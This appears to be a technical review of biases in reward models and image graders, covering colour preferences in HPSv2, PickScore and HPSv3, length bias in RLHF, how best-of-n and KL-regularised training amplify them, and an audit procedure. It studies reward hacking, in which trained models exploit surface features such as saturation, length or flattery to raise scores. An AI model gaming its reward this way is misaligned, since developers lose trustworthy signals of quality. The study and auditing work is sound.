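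Filtering can also make a dataset more colourful even when the grader doesn't respond to colour. Taylor and colleagues found that the 25 most common websites among pictures scoring at least 6.5 supplied 52% of those pictures, while the top 25 in the wider dataset supplied 36% of its pictures. A larger share of the high-scoring pictures came from sites where photographers and artists share or sell their work. If those photographers tend to strengthen the colours in their pictures, selecting their work for its composition would also make the dataset more colourful.

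In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that filtering by aesthetic score introduces hidden biases. For example, a picture can score badly because it is deliberately blurred. When they trained Krea 2, an image generator, they used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures. They offer no measurements to support their judgement about bias, and their company promotes the generator for its range of styles.

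### HPSv2 and PickScore on the same generators

The claim that graders have opposite colour biases comes from Shen and colleagues, who studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each prompt, the generator produced 16 versions, and a grader scored them all. The highest-scoring version became the preferred example for direct preference optimisation, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected example. They did this with each of nine graders.

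After looking at sample outputs, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, and that PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. They didn't measure brightness or saturation.

The figures show pictures from the HPSv2-trained generator beside pictures from the PickScore-trained one, but omit the matching pictures from the untrained generator. This comparison suggests that HPSv2 training produces brighter pictures than PickScore training does. It is weaker evidence that PickScore gives dim pictures higher scores, because an ordinary picture can look dim next to a very bright one.

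The strength of the training may also have differed between graders. Before their later experiments, the researchers tuned the settings for each grader separately, and with BrushNet they chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for HPSv2 and 10⁻⁷ for PickScore. A rate 100 times higher can change a generator much more in the same number of steps, though the HPSv2 runs also had a setting that held the generator closer to its original behaviour. If the sample pictures came from these runs, heavier training could explain some of the garish colours.

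The paper's main comparison used the same settings for every grader. If HPSv2 and PickScore scored pictures in opposite ways overall, training a generator on one should lower its score from the other. The table shows average scores on BrushBench, one of the two test sets. In the random row, the preferred and rejected examples were chosen at random.

| Training | BrushNet: HPSv2 score | BrushNet: PickScore | FLUX: HPSv2 score | FLUX: PickScore |
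|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.509 | 22.133 | 27.476 | 22.327 |
| Random | 27.501 | 22.130 | 27.475 | 22.328 |
| On HPSv2 | 27.818 | 22.137 | 27.605 | 22.356 |
| On PickScore | 27.322 | 22.254 | 27.530 | 22.341 |

Only one of the four combinations fits the prediction. Training BrushNet on PickScore lowered its HPSv2 score, but training it on HPSv2 left its PickScore almost unchanged. With FLUX, training on either grader raised both scores, and training on HPSv2 raised PickScore slightly more than training on PickScore did. Overall, then, the two graders do not reward opposite qualities. They may still score colour differently, because both scores also depend on other things, such as how well the new part fits the rest of the picture.

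The 16 versions of each picture would have allowed a better test, because they all came from the same generator before any training on the grader. For each prompt, the researchers could have measured the brightness and saturation of every version and correlated them with each grader's scores. Even a weak correlation with brightness could teach a generator to make brighter pictures if it trained on thousands of pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring versions. If score and brightness both follow a bell curve and correlate at .10, the highest-scoring of 16 versions will on average be 0.35 standard deviations brighter than the lowest-scoring one.

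Whether stronger colours improve a picture depends on how colourful the generator's pictures already are. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate pictures from the generators BrushNet and FLUX out of 100 for appearance, structure and fit to the prompt. BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2 and 82.7 after training on PickScore. FLUX scored 83.9, 84.7 and 84.2 respectively. The researchers argue that HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures too colourful but improved FLUX's plainer ones. The BrushNet result fits this explanation, but the FLUX result adds little support because training on random pairs alone changed its rating by 0.4 points.

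Training on pairs chosen by averaging all the graders' rankings gave ratings of 82.2 for BrushNet and 84.6 for FLUX, close to those from the best single grader in each case. Averaging may help because the graders' colour preferences partly cancel out, but it could equally help by reducing other errors that the graders don't share.

### Reinforcement learning on HPSv2

Stronger evidence about HPSv2 comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards:

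- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects appear
- ORM, a language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

The generator trained on HPSv2 tended to produce vibrant backgrounds and striking, often over-saturated colours. Adding the detector didn't fix this. The generators trained only on the detector or the prompt checker made simpler pictures centred on the requested objects. All four runs started from the same generator and used the same training prompts, so there is good reason to attribute the colours to HPSv2.

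As in the inpainting study, though, the evidence for over-saturation comes from visual inspection. The researchers tracked scores from eight graders during training, and the scores of the HPSv2-trained generator began to collapse after about 1,200 steps, but none of those scores measures colour separately.

GPT-4o also rated pictures generated from WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge. The table gives its ratings for realism and aesthetic quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

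| Reward | Small: realism | Small: aesthetics | Large: realism | Large: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .355 | .379 | .547 | .553 |
| HPSv2 | .452 | .612 | .475 | .653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | .576 | .547 | .661 | .582 |

Training on HPSv2 made the large generator's pictures more attractive but less realistic, as we would expect from exaggerated colour. The small generator's pictures improved in both respects, so HPSv2 training doesn't always reduce realism. Its pictures were much less realistic to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

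Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model that checks for unintended defects. Including it raised realism and lowered the aesthetic rating for both generators. They attribute the lower rating to less exaggerated colour. But ArtifactReward's instructions mention irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, not saturation, and GPT-4o's ratings can't distinguish a change in colour from a reduction in duplicated limbs. Calculating the average saturation of each generator's pictures would have shown whether saturation fell.

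The existing graders were also poor at detecting such defects. In 202 pairs where only one picture had a visible defect, HPSv2 gave the other picture the higher score in 108, not clearly more often than chance. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor did so in only 84, and ImageReward did so in 133, with seven ties. A generator trained on HPSv2 could therefore score higher by using stronger colours while losing little for malformed objects.

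Over-saturation can also appear in a generator that hasn't been trained on any preference grader. Lee and colleagues report that high saturation was common in early versions of Krea 2, before they trained it on preferences or rewards, and that training on a small set of hand-picked pictures helped correct it. A saturated picture from a finished generator is weak evidence about the reward used to train it, so a tester needs to compare the generator before and after that training.

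### When the user asks for a dark or faded picture

A grader's preference for bright pictures does more harm when the user has asked for something else. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders give lower scores to pictures that follow such a request.

They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities people usually dislike, such as blur, poor lighting, faded colour or visual noise. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. A large vision-language model then judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgements agreed strongly with people's. Each grader scored both pictures against the rewritten caption and was counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that followed the request.

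| Grader | Correct |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L, no preference training | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L, no preference training | 96.5% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which only measure how well a picture matches a text, did best, so the rewritten captions weren't too difficult for networks of this kind. HPSv3, the newest and largest of the preference graders, usually chose the conventionally attractive picture over the one the user had asked for.

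One caption asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus in faded colours. HPSv3 gave 11.89 to the picture that followed this description and 14.56 to an ordinary picture of the same subject. A preference for brightness may have contributed to the gap, but the two pictures were generated separately and differed in more than light and colour. The captions also mixed darkness with blur, distortion and poor composition, so the overall accuracies can't show how much each contributed.

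Vivid colour doesn't guarantee a high score from HPSv3. Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, with its orange sky, scored 5.23, while typical attractive AI pictures score between 10 and 15.

The test also favours graders that ignore quality. A preference grader is supposed to measure both how good a picture looks and how well it fits the prompt, and this test deliberately puts the two in conflict. PickScore may have beaten HPSv2.1 because it tolerates dim pictures, as Shen and colleagues would predict, or because it gives the prompt more weight. Guo and colleagues argue that the graders with low accuracies work as their developers intended, but that the intention is wrong because a general taste shouldn't override an explicit request.

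Training on these graders can give generators the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator that its developers trained using HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for how well a picture matches its prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture DanceFlux made from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption. Flux did significantly better before this training.

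A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore showed no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten captions (p = .57). Its pictures were still more conventional than the original generator's, according to a separate model that assessed features such as lighting and colour. The PickScore and HPSv2.1 cases involve different generators and training methods, so differences between their results can't be attributed to the grader alone.

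The preference is easier to find in VisionReward, a grader that rates features such as lighting and colour separately and combines the ratings with a linear regression. Guo and colleagues say VisionReward gives too much weight to brightness and could penalise deliberate low saturation. A developer who agrees could reduce the weight on those features, which isn't possible with a grader that produces only one number.

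### Do people choose the vivid picture too?

Many people like vivid pictures, so a grader that favours them may be correctly reproducing its raters' choices. For the inpainting study, volunteers chose between the pictures in 500 random pairs. HPSv2 matched their choices on 82% of the pairs, PickScore and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor on 80%, and ImageReward on 77%. The gap between HPSv2 and PickScore could easily be chance, so despite their difference over colour, neither was clearly closer to what these volunteers liked.

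People also tend to like the pictures that graders select. *ImageReward* (2023) had each of three graders pick the best of 64 pictures from a generator. In human comparisons with the same generator's ordinary output, the selected picture won 67% of the time for HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, 72% for PickScore and 73% for ImageReward. Training the generator on each grader instead gave win rates of only 53%, 57% and 58%. The graders respond to something people value, but these results can't show how much of it is colour.

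HPSv2 and PickScore could favour opposite kinds of picture and both accurately reflect their raters' choices. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), PickScore learned from people who wrote their own prompts in a web app and then chose between two results. HPSv2 learned from annotators who judged pictures for existing prompts, many of which ChatGPT had edited to remove style words. Someone who typed "gloomy alley, film noir" has a reason to choose the darker picture, while an annotator who sees only "an alley" does not. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the same paper describes pictures from generators trained with PickScore as more aesthetically pleasing than those from generators trained with HPSv2, without mentioning dim or muted colours.

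In pairs that the grader hadn't trained on, a tester could compare how often the grader and the original human raters chose the more saturated picture, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with longer answers. The same comparison works for brightness and contrast. It can't show how the grader scores colours stronger than any in the dataset, which requires the edited pictures and rating curves described earlier.

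Even a perfectly accurate grader can lead to more vivid pictures than people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more vivid of two otherwise equal pictures. In a Bradley–Terry model, which PickScore and HPSv3 both use, a score gap of 0.41 represents this preference correctly. But a program that keeps the higher-scoring picture will choose the vivid one every time, including for the 40% of people who prefer the other.

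## Does a score that passes stay sound once it is used as a reward?

A score that passes may not stay sound, because optimisation can turn a weak dependence on a surface feature into a large change in what a model writes. Suppose a score correlates .3 with length among a model's answers to the same prompt. Length then accounts for only 9% of the variance in the score, but under best-of-16 selection the chosen answer will on average be about half a standard deviation longer than the model's typical answer.

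### How selection amplifies a correlation

Let S be the score and L the length, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, length splits into a part that follows the score and a remainder E that is independent of it:

$$L = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

Choosing by score tells us nothing about E, which still averages 0 among the chosen answers. So only the first part contributes:

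$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_{16})] = .3 \times 1.766 = .53$$

The 1.766 is the average highest value in 16 random draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly with the number of draws.

| Answers per prompt | Average highest score | Extra length if ρ = .1 | Extra length if ρ = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | .10 | .31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | .18 | .53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | .23 | .70 |
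| 1,000 | 3.24 | .32 | .97 |

Some of this extra length may be deserved, because better answers may also be longer. If the score correlates r_SQ with true quality, the chosen answer is 1.766 × r_SQ standard deviations better than average, and ordinary answers of that quality are longer by r_QL times as much. What remains is

$$1.766\,(r_{SL} - r_{SQ}\,r_{QL})$$

The bracketed term is the numerator of excess dependence, with true quality in place of human ratings. If the score correlates .5 with quality and quality correlates .3 with length, quality accounts for half of the .53.

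### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The ideal result of this training has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis. Each answer y to a prompt x keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score R:

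$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

If scores and lengths follow bell curves, this lengthens the average answer by ρσ/β standard deviations of length, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Setting β to .57σ gives an increase of .53 standard deviations, the same as best-of-16. Setting it to .1σ gives 3, which best-of-n couldn't match with any practical number of samples. That last figure isn't a forecast, because real lengths don't follow a bell curve that far out and training may stop early.

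The formula also shows why the scale of a score matters. Doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β, so the answers drift twice as far. An audit based only on rankings or correlations can't detect this, because doubling leaves both unchanged.

### How much of the early gains came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this amplification in *A Long Way to Go*. They used PPO, then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT's human comparisons; Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and RLCD, which has machine-generated preferences about conversations.

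They sorted answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens. They then calculated how much the reward rose within each band, where length was nearly constant, and compared this with the overall rise.

| | Pairs where the preferred answer was longer | Correlation of reward and length, same prompt | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
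| WebGPT | 55.7% | .72 | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | .55 | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | .67 | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. But the scores from the reward model trained on their choices correlated closely with length, and almost all of the reward gained in training came with longer answers.

The 2.0% is imprecise because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be larger partly because its answers were already near the output length limit before training. The method also attributes any useful information in the longer answers to their length.

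They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated human judges preferred the resulting answers over those from the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With the trained reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, although on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model learned to be more descriptive instead. Whatever the cause, beating the starting model was poor evidence that a reward model had learned anything about quality beyond length.

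### Penalties, fitted corrections and separate heads

The simplest repair is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty scaled to the spread of the rewards, but on WebGPT and Stack the reward then did not rise during training. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and they beat answers from ordinary training only 44% of the time. A fixed penalty is also hard to set because the relationship between reward and length changes as the model's outputs change.

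A second repair estimates the effect of length from a set of scored outputs and subtracts it from the scores. Huang and colleagues used LOESS to fit a flexible curve. Lamparth and colleagues tested their correction on five reward models, four of them state of the art. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from .316 to .037.

Among answers to the same prompt, the correction worked badly. On AlpacaEval, the four stronger models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was larger in magnitude than before. On the maths problems in GSM8K, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and the four stronger models did so more than their original correlations would suggest. Best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model. A correction fitted across prompts can therefore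 remove the wrong amount of the length effect for best-of-n selection.

The third repair builds the separation into the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) describes Odin, the two-part model that Bu and colleagues later compared with their own. One output, or *head*, predicts quality (Q) and the other predicts a reward for length (V). Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. Two further terms in the training loss keep the heads apart:

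$$|\text{corr}(Q, \text{length})| - \text{corr}(V, \text{length}) \qquad\qquad |w_Q \cdot w_V|$$

Minimising the first removes the quality head's correlation with length and makes the length head's correlation as strong as possible. Minimising the second makes the two heads' weights, w, point in unrelated directions. Developers then discard the length head before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues' earlier method also discarded a second model, but that model had to learn the length bias on its own from inputs scrambled with random noise.

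The quality head's correlation with length was −.03, and its accuracy on held-out preferences was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But the quality head was right in 82.4% of pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and only 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head chose it in about 73%. The ordinary model chose it in about 78%. The correlation may be near zero because it pools answers to different prompts, while the quality head still tends to choose the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

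Odin did help in training. GPT-4 judged chatbots trained with it better than chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model whose answers were of similar average length, whenever that average was 210 tokens or more. Eight student raters also preferred answers from chatbots trained with Odin to answers from chatbots trained with a length penalty. *ODIN* reports the trained chatbots' answer lengths, GPT-4's verdicts and results on four benchmarks, but not whether the chatbots became more confident or more inclined to flatter.

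### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can increase another, which they call *reward bias substitution*. Their analysis starts with a list of features, Φ, such as length and stated confidence. They fit the best linear prediction of the score R from these features on the audit distribution, then subtract the term for the targeted feature, φᵢ:

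$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi R] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{new}} = R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

These are ordinary regression coefficients. If length is the target, its coefficient on the audit outputs is now exactly 0 and the others haven't changed, so an audit of length on those outputs passes by construction.

Training responds differently because the features are also related to one another in the starting model's outputs. Suppose that model's longer answers contain more hedges, such as "this may depend on". A reward for length then indirectly rewards hedging. Removing it makes the model sound more confident, even though the score's coefficient for confidence is the same as before. With bell curves, the effect on any other feature φⱼ on the policy-induced distribution is

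$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g_i\,\text{cov}_{\text{start}}(\phi_i,\phi_j)}{\beta}$$

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a model trained on the repaired score with one trained on the original. They compare the two models on the true reward, meaning what the developer wants, and on the average of all the other nuisance features on the list.

| True reward | Other nuisance features stay put | At least one moves |
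|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Doesn't change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add another category for repairs whose outcome depends on which audit distribution the coefficients came from. Scores that look identical before training can end up in different cells of this table.

### Why the audit can't tell these outcomes apart

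The proof uses one score, one audit set and four starting models. The score is the sum of three features, called length, confidence and accuracy, and the developer cares only about accuracy. The features are unrelated in the audit set, so the repair removes length from the sum. The starting models differ in how length relates to the other two features. The table gives the effects of the repair when β is 1.

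| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −.50 | 0 | +.50 | Successful repair |
| .50 | −.50 | −.50 | +.50 | Contaminated success |
| .50 | .25 | −.50 | −.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | .50 | 0 | −.50 | Overcorrection |

The audit data are the same in every row, including the original scores, the repaired scores, the features and the true reward. So no benchmark on those outputs can distinguish the four cases, however elaborate it is, and neither can perfect human ratings of them.

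A second theorem states that measuring the outputs of the two trained models is enough to determine the outcome. This is true almost by definition, because changes in those outputs define the outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the developer can measure the true reward, which in practice means collecting new human ratings or using tasks with checkable answers.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

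Lamparth and colleagues also produced the problem in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | .80 | .84 |
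| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | .72 | .65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | .56 | .41 |

The third row is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where chance is .50. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

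Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage, but how it did so is less certain. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in other ways, such as by leaving less room for reasoning. The researchers also chose the penalty by hand rather than fitting it to a measured bias. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the same reward model was already less accurate when the correct maths answer was much longer, so it may not have needed a length penalty.

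Their data on sycophancy show that correlations between features don't always predict the effects of training. They examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training runs, penalising length had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user, even though this correlation suggests that it might encourage flattery.

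Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had reported enough evidence to establish success, though this doesn't show that the repairs failed. Five had lowered the true reward in at least one setting. One of these was Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction from the activations, which still helped four of five reward models in the new tests. Another 12 had reported better results after optimisation but had not tracked the other features needed to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 had not measured the true reward after optimisation, and none of the 30 had measured confidence after optimisation.

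### What the theorem leaves standing

The proof assumes that the audit set doesn't come from the starting model. If it does, and the developer knows β, she can weight each audit output by the exponential factor given earlier and estimate the trained model's averages without training it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The reweighting works only for mild optimisation, because a few high-scoring outputs soon receive most of the weight. If scores are normally distributed and β equals their standard deviation, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample 37% of its size. If β is a third of the standard deviation, 10,000 weighted outputs are about as informative as one unweighted output.

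The theorem also shows only that the four outcomes can look alike, not how often they do. In its example, a developer could have told the starting models apart by sampling their outputs and measuring how length correlates with confidence and accuracy. The classification is strict, since it counts any change in a nuisance feature as substitution. In the second row of the proof's table, the repair makes answers more accurate and less confident, which many developers would welcome.

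Checks before use can therefore still rule out a score with little effort, because a grader that rewards padding in a model's own answers would push that model towards padding during training. They can also show which features are likely to change, provided the outputs come from the model that developers intend to train. But passing these checks can't replace measurements after optimisation, and even those measurements cover only the features on the list.

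### A procedure for a score about to become a reward

The checks below start with those that take the least work. The numerical limits are examples, and developers should choose their own based on how much harm drift would cause.

1. Write down the criterion and the features. For text, the list should include at least length, formatting, stated confidence and sycophancy, and for pictures, brightness, contrast, saturation and resolution. Say when each feature is part of quality. Stop if raters can't agree on whether a longer answer or a brighter picture is better for these prompts, because none of the later results will have a clear meaning.

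2. Set tolerances before scoring anything. Suppose a drift of 0.2 standard deviations beyond what quality justifies is acceptable. For best-of-16, the score's undeserved correlation with the feature can then be at most .2 / 1.77 = .11. For reinforcement learning with β at a fifth of the score's standard deviation, it can be only .04. Stop if the planned sample is too small to measure this. A 90% interval of ±.04 around a correlation near zero takes about 1,700 unrelated answers, and more if the answers share prompts.

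3. Collect several outputs per prompt from the model to be trained, with at least two human ratings of each, and compare the score with simple baselines. Stop if a word count or sharpness filter predicts the ratings about as well as the score does. Before continuing, find outputs on which the feature and quality disagree, and check that the score does better there.

4. Calculate partial correlations within prompts, correcting for the reliability of the ratings. Stop if the interval for surviving agreement includes zero and the feature isn't part of quality. Excess dependence above the tolerance is a reason to hold off training until the edits show whether the feature itself raises the score.

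5. Make harmless edits in several unrelated ways, and have people confirm that quality hasn't changed. Stop if the interval for the change in score extends beyond the tolerance in either direction. A wide interval calls for more data, not for a pass.

6. Make edits that do change quality, such as removing a needed fact or adding an error. Stop if the grader misses more of the serious ones than the use can bear. For pictures, compare the score with human ratings as each edit gets stronger. Stop if the score keeps rising after the ratings have begun to fall, at any strength the generator could plausibly reach.

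7. Run best-of-n with 4, 16 and 64 outputs per prompt, using the intended model and at least one from a different developer. Lamparth and colleagues recommend two starting models of different origins because the same score can have different effects on each. For every listed feature, compare the chosen outputs with randomly picked outputs for the same prompts. Have people rate both without knowing which is which, since the old ratings don't show whether the score still works at the top of its range. If score and quality correlate at .5, the chosen output should be about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 standard deviations better at the three sizes. Stop if the ratings level off or fall while the score keeps rising, if any feature drifts beyond its tolerance, or if the score works for only one of the models.

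8. For reinforcement learning, do a short training run at the intended β and repeat the measurements from step 7 at regular checkpoints. Record the standard deviation of the scores as well, because a change in scale alters the strength of training. Stop at the first checkpoint where human ratings fall or a feature leaves its tolerance, even if the reward is still rising.

If a developer repairs the score after any of these failures, she should treat the repaired version as a new score and return to step 3. From step 7 onwards, she should run the original score alongside it, because only that comparison can show whether the repair removed the bias or moved it to another feature.
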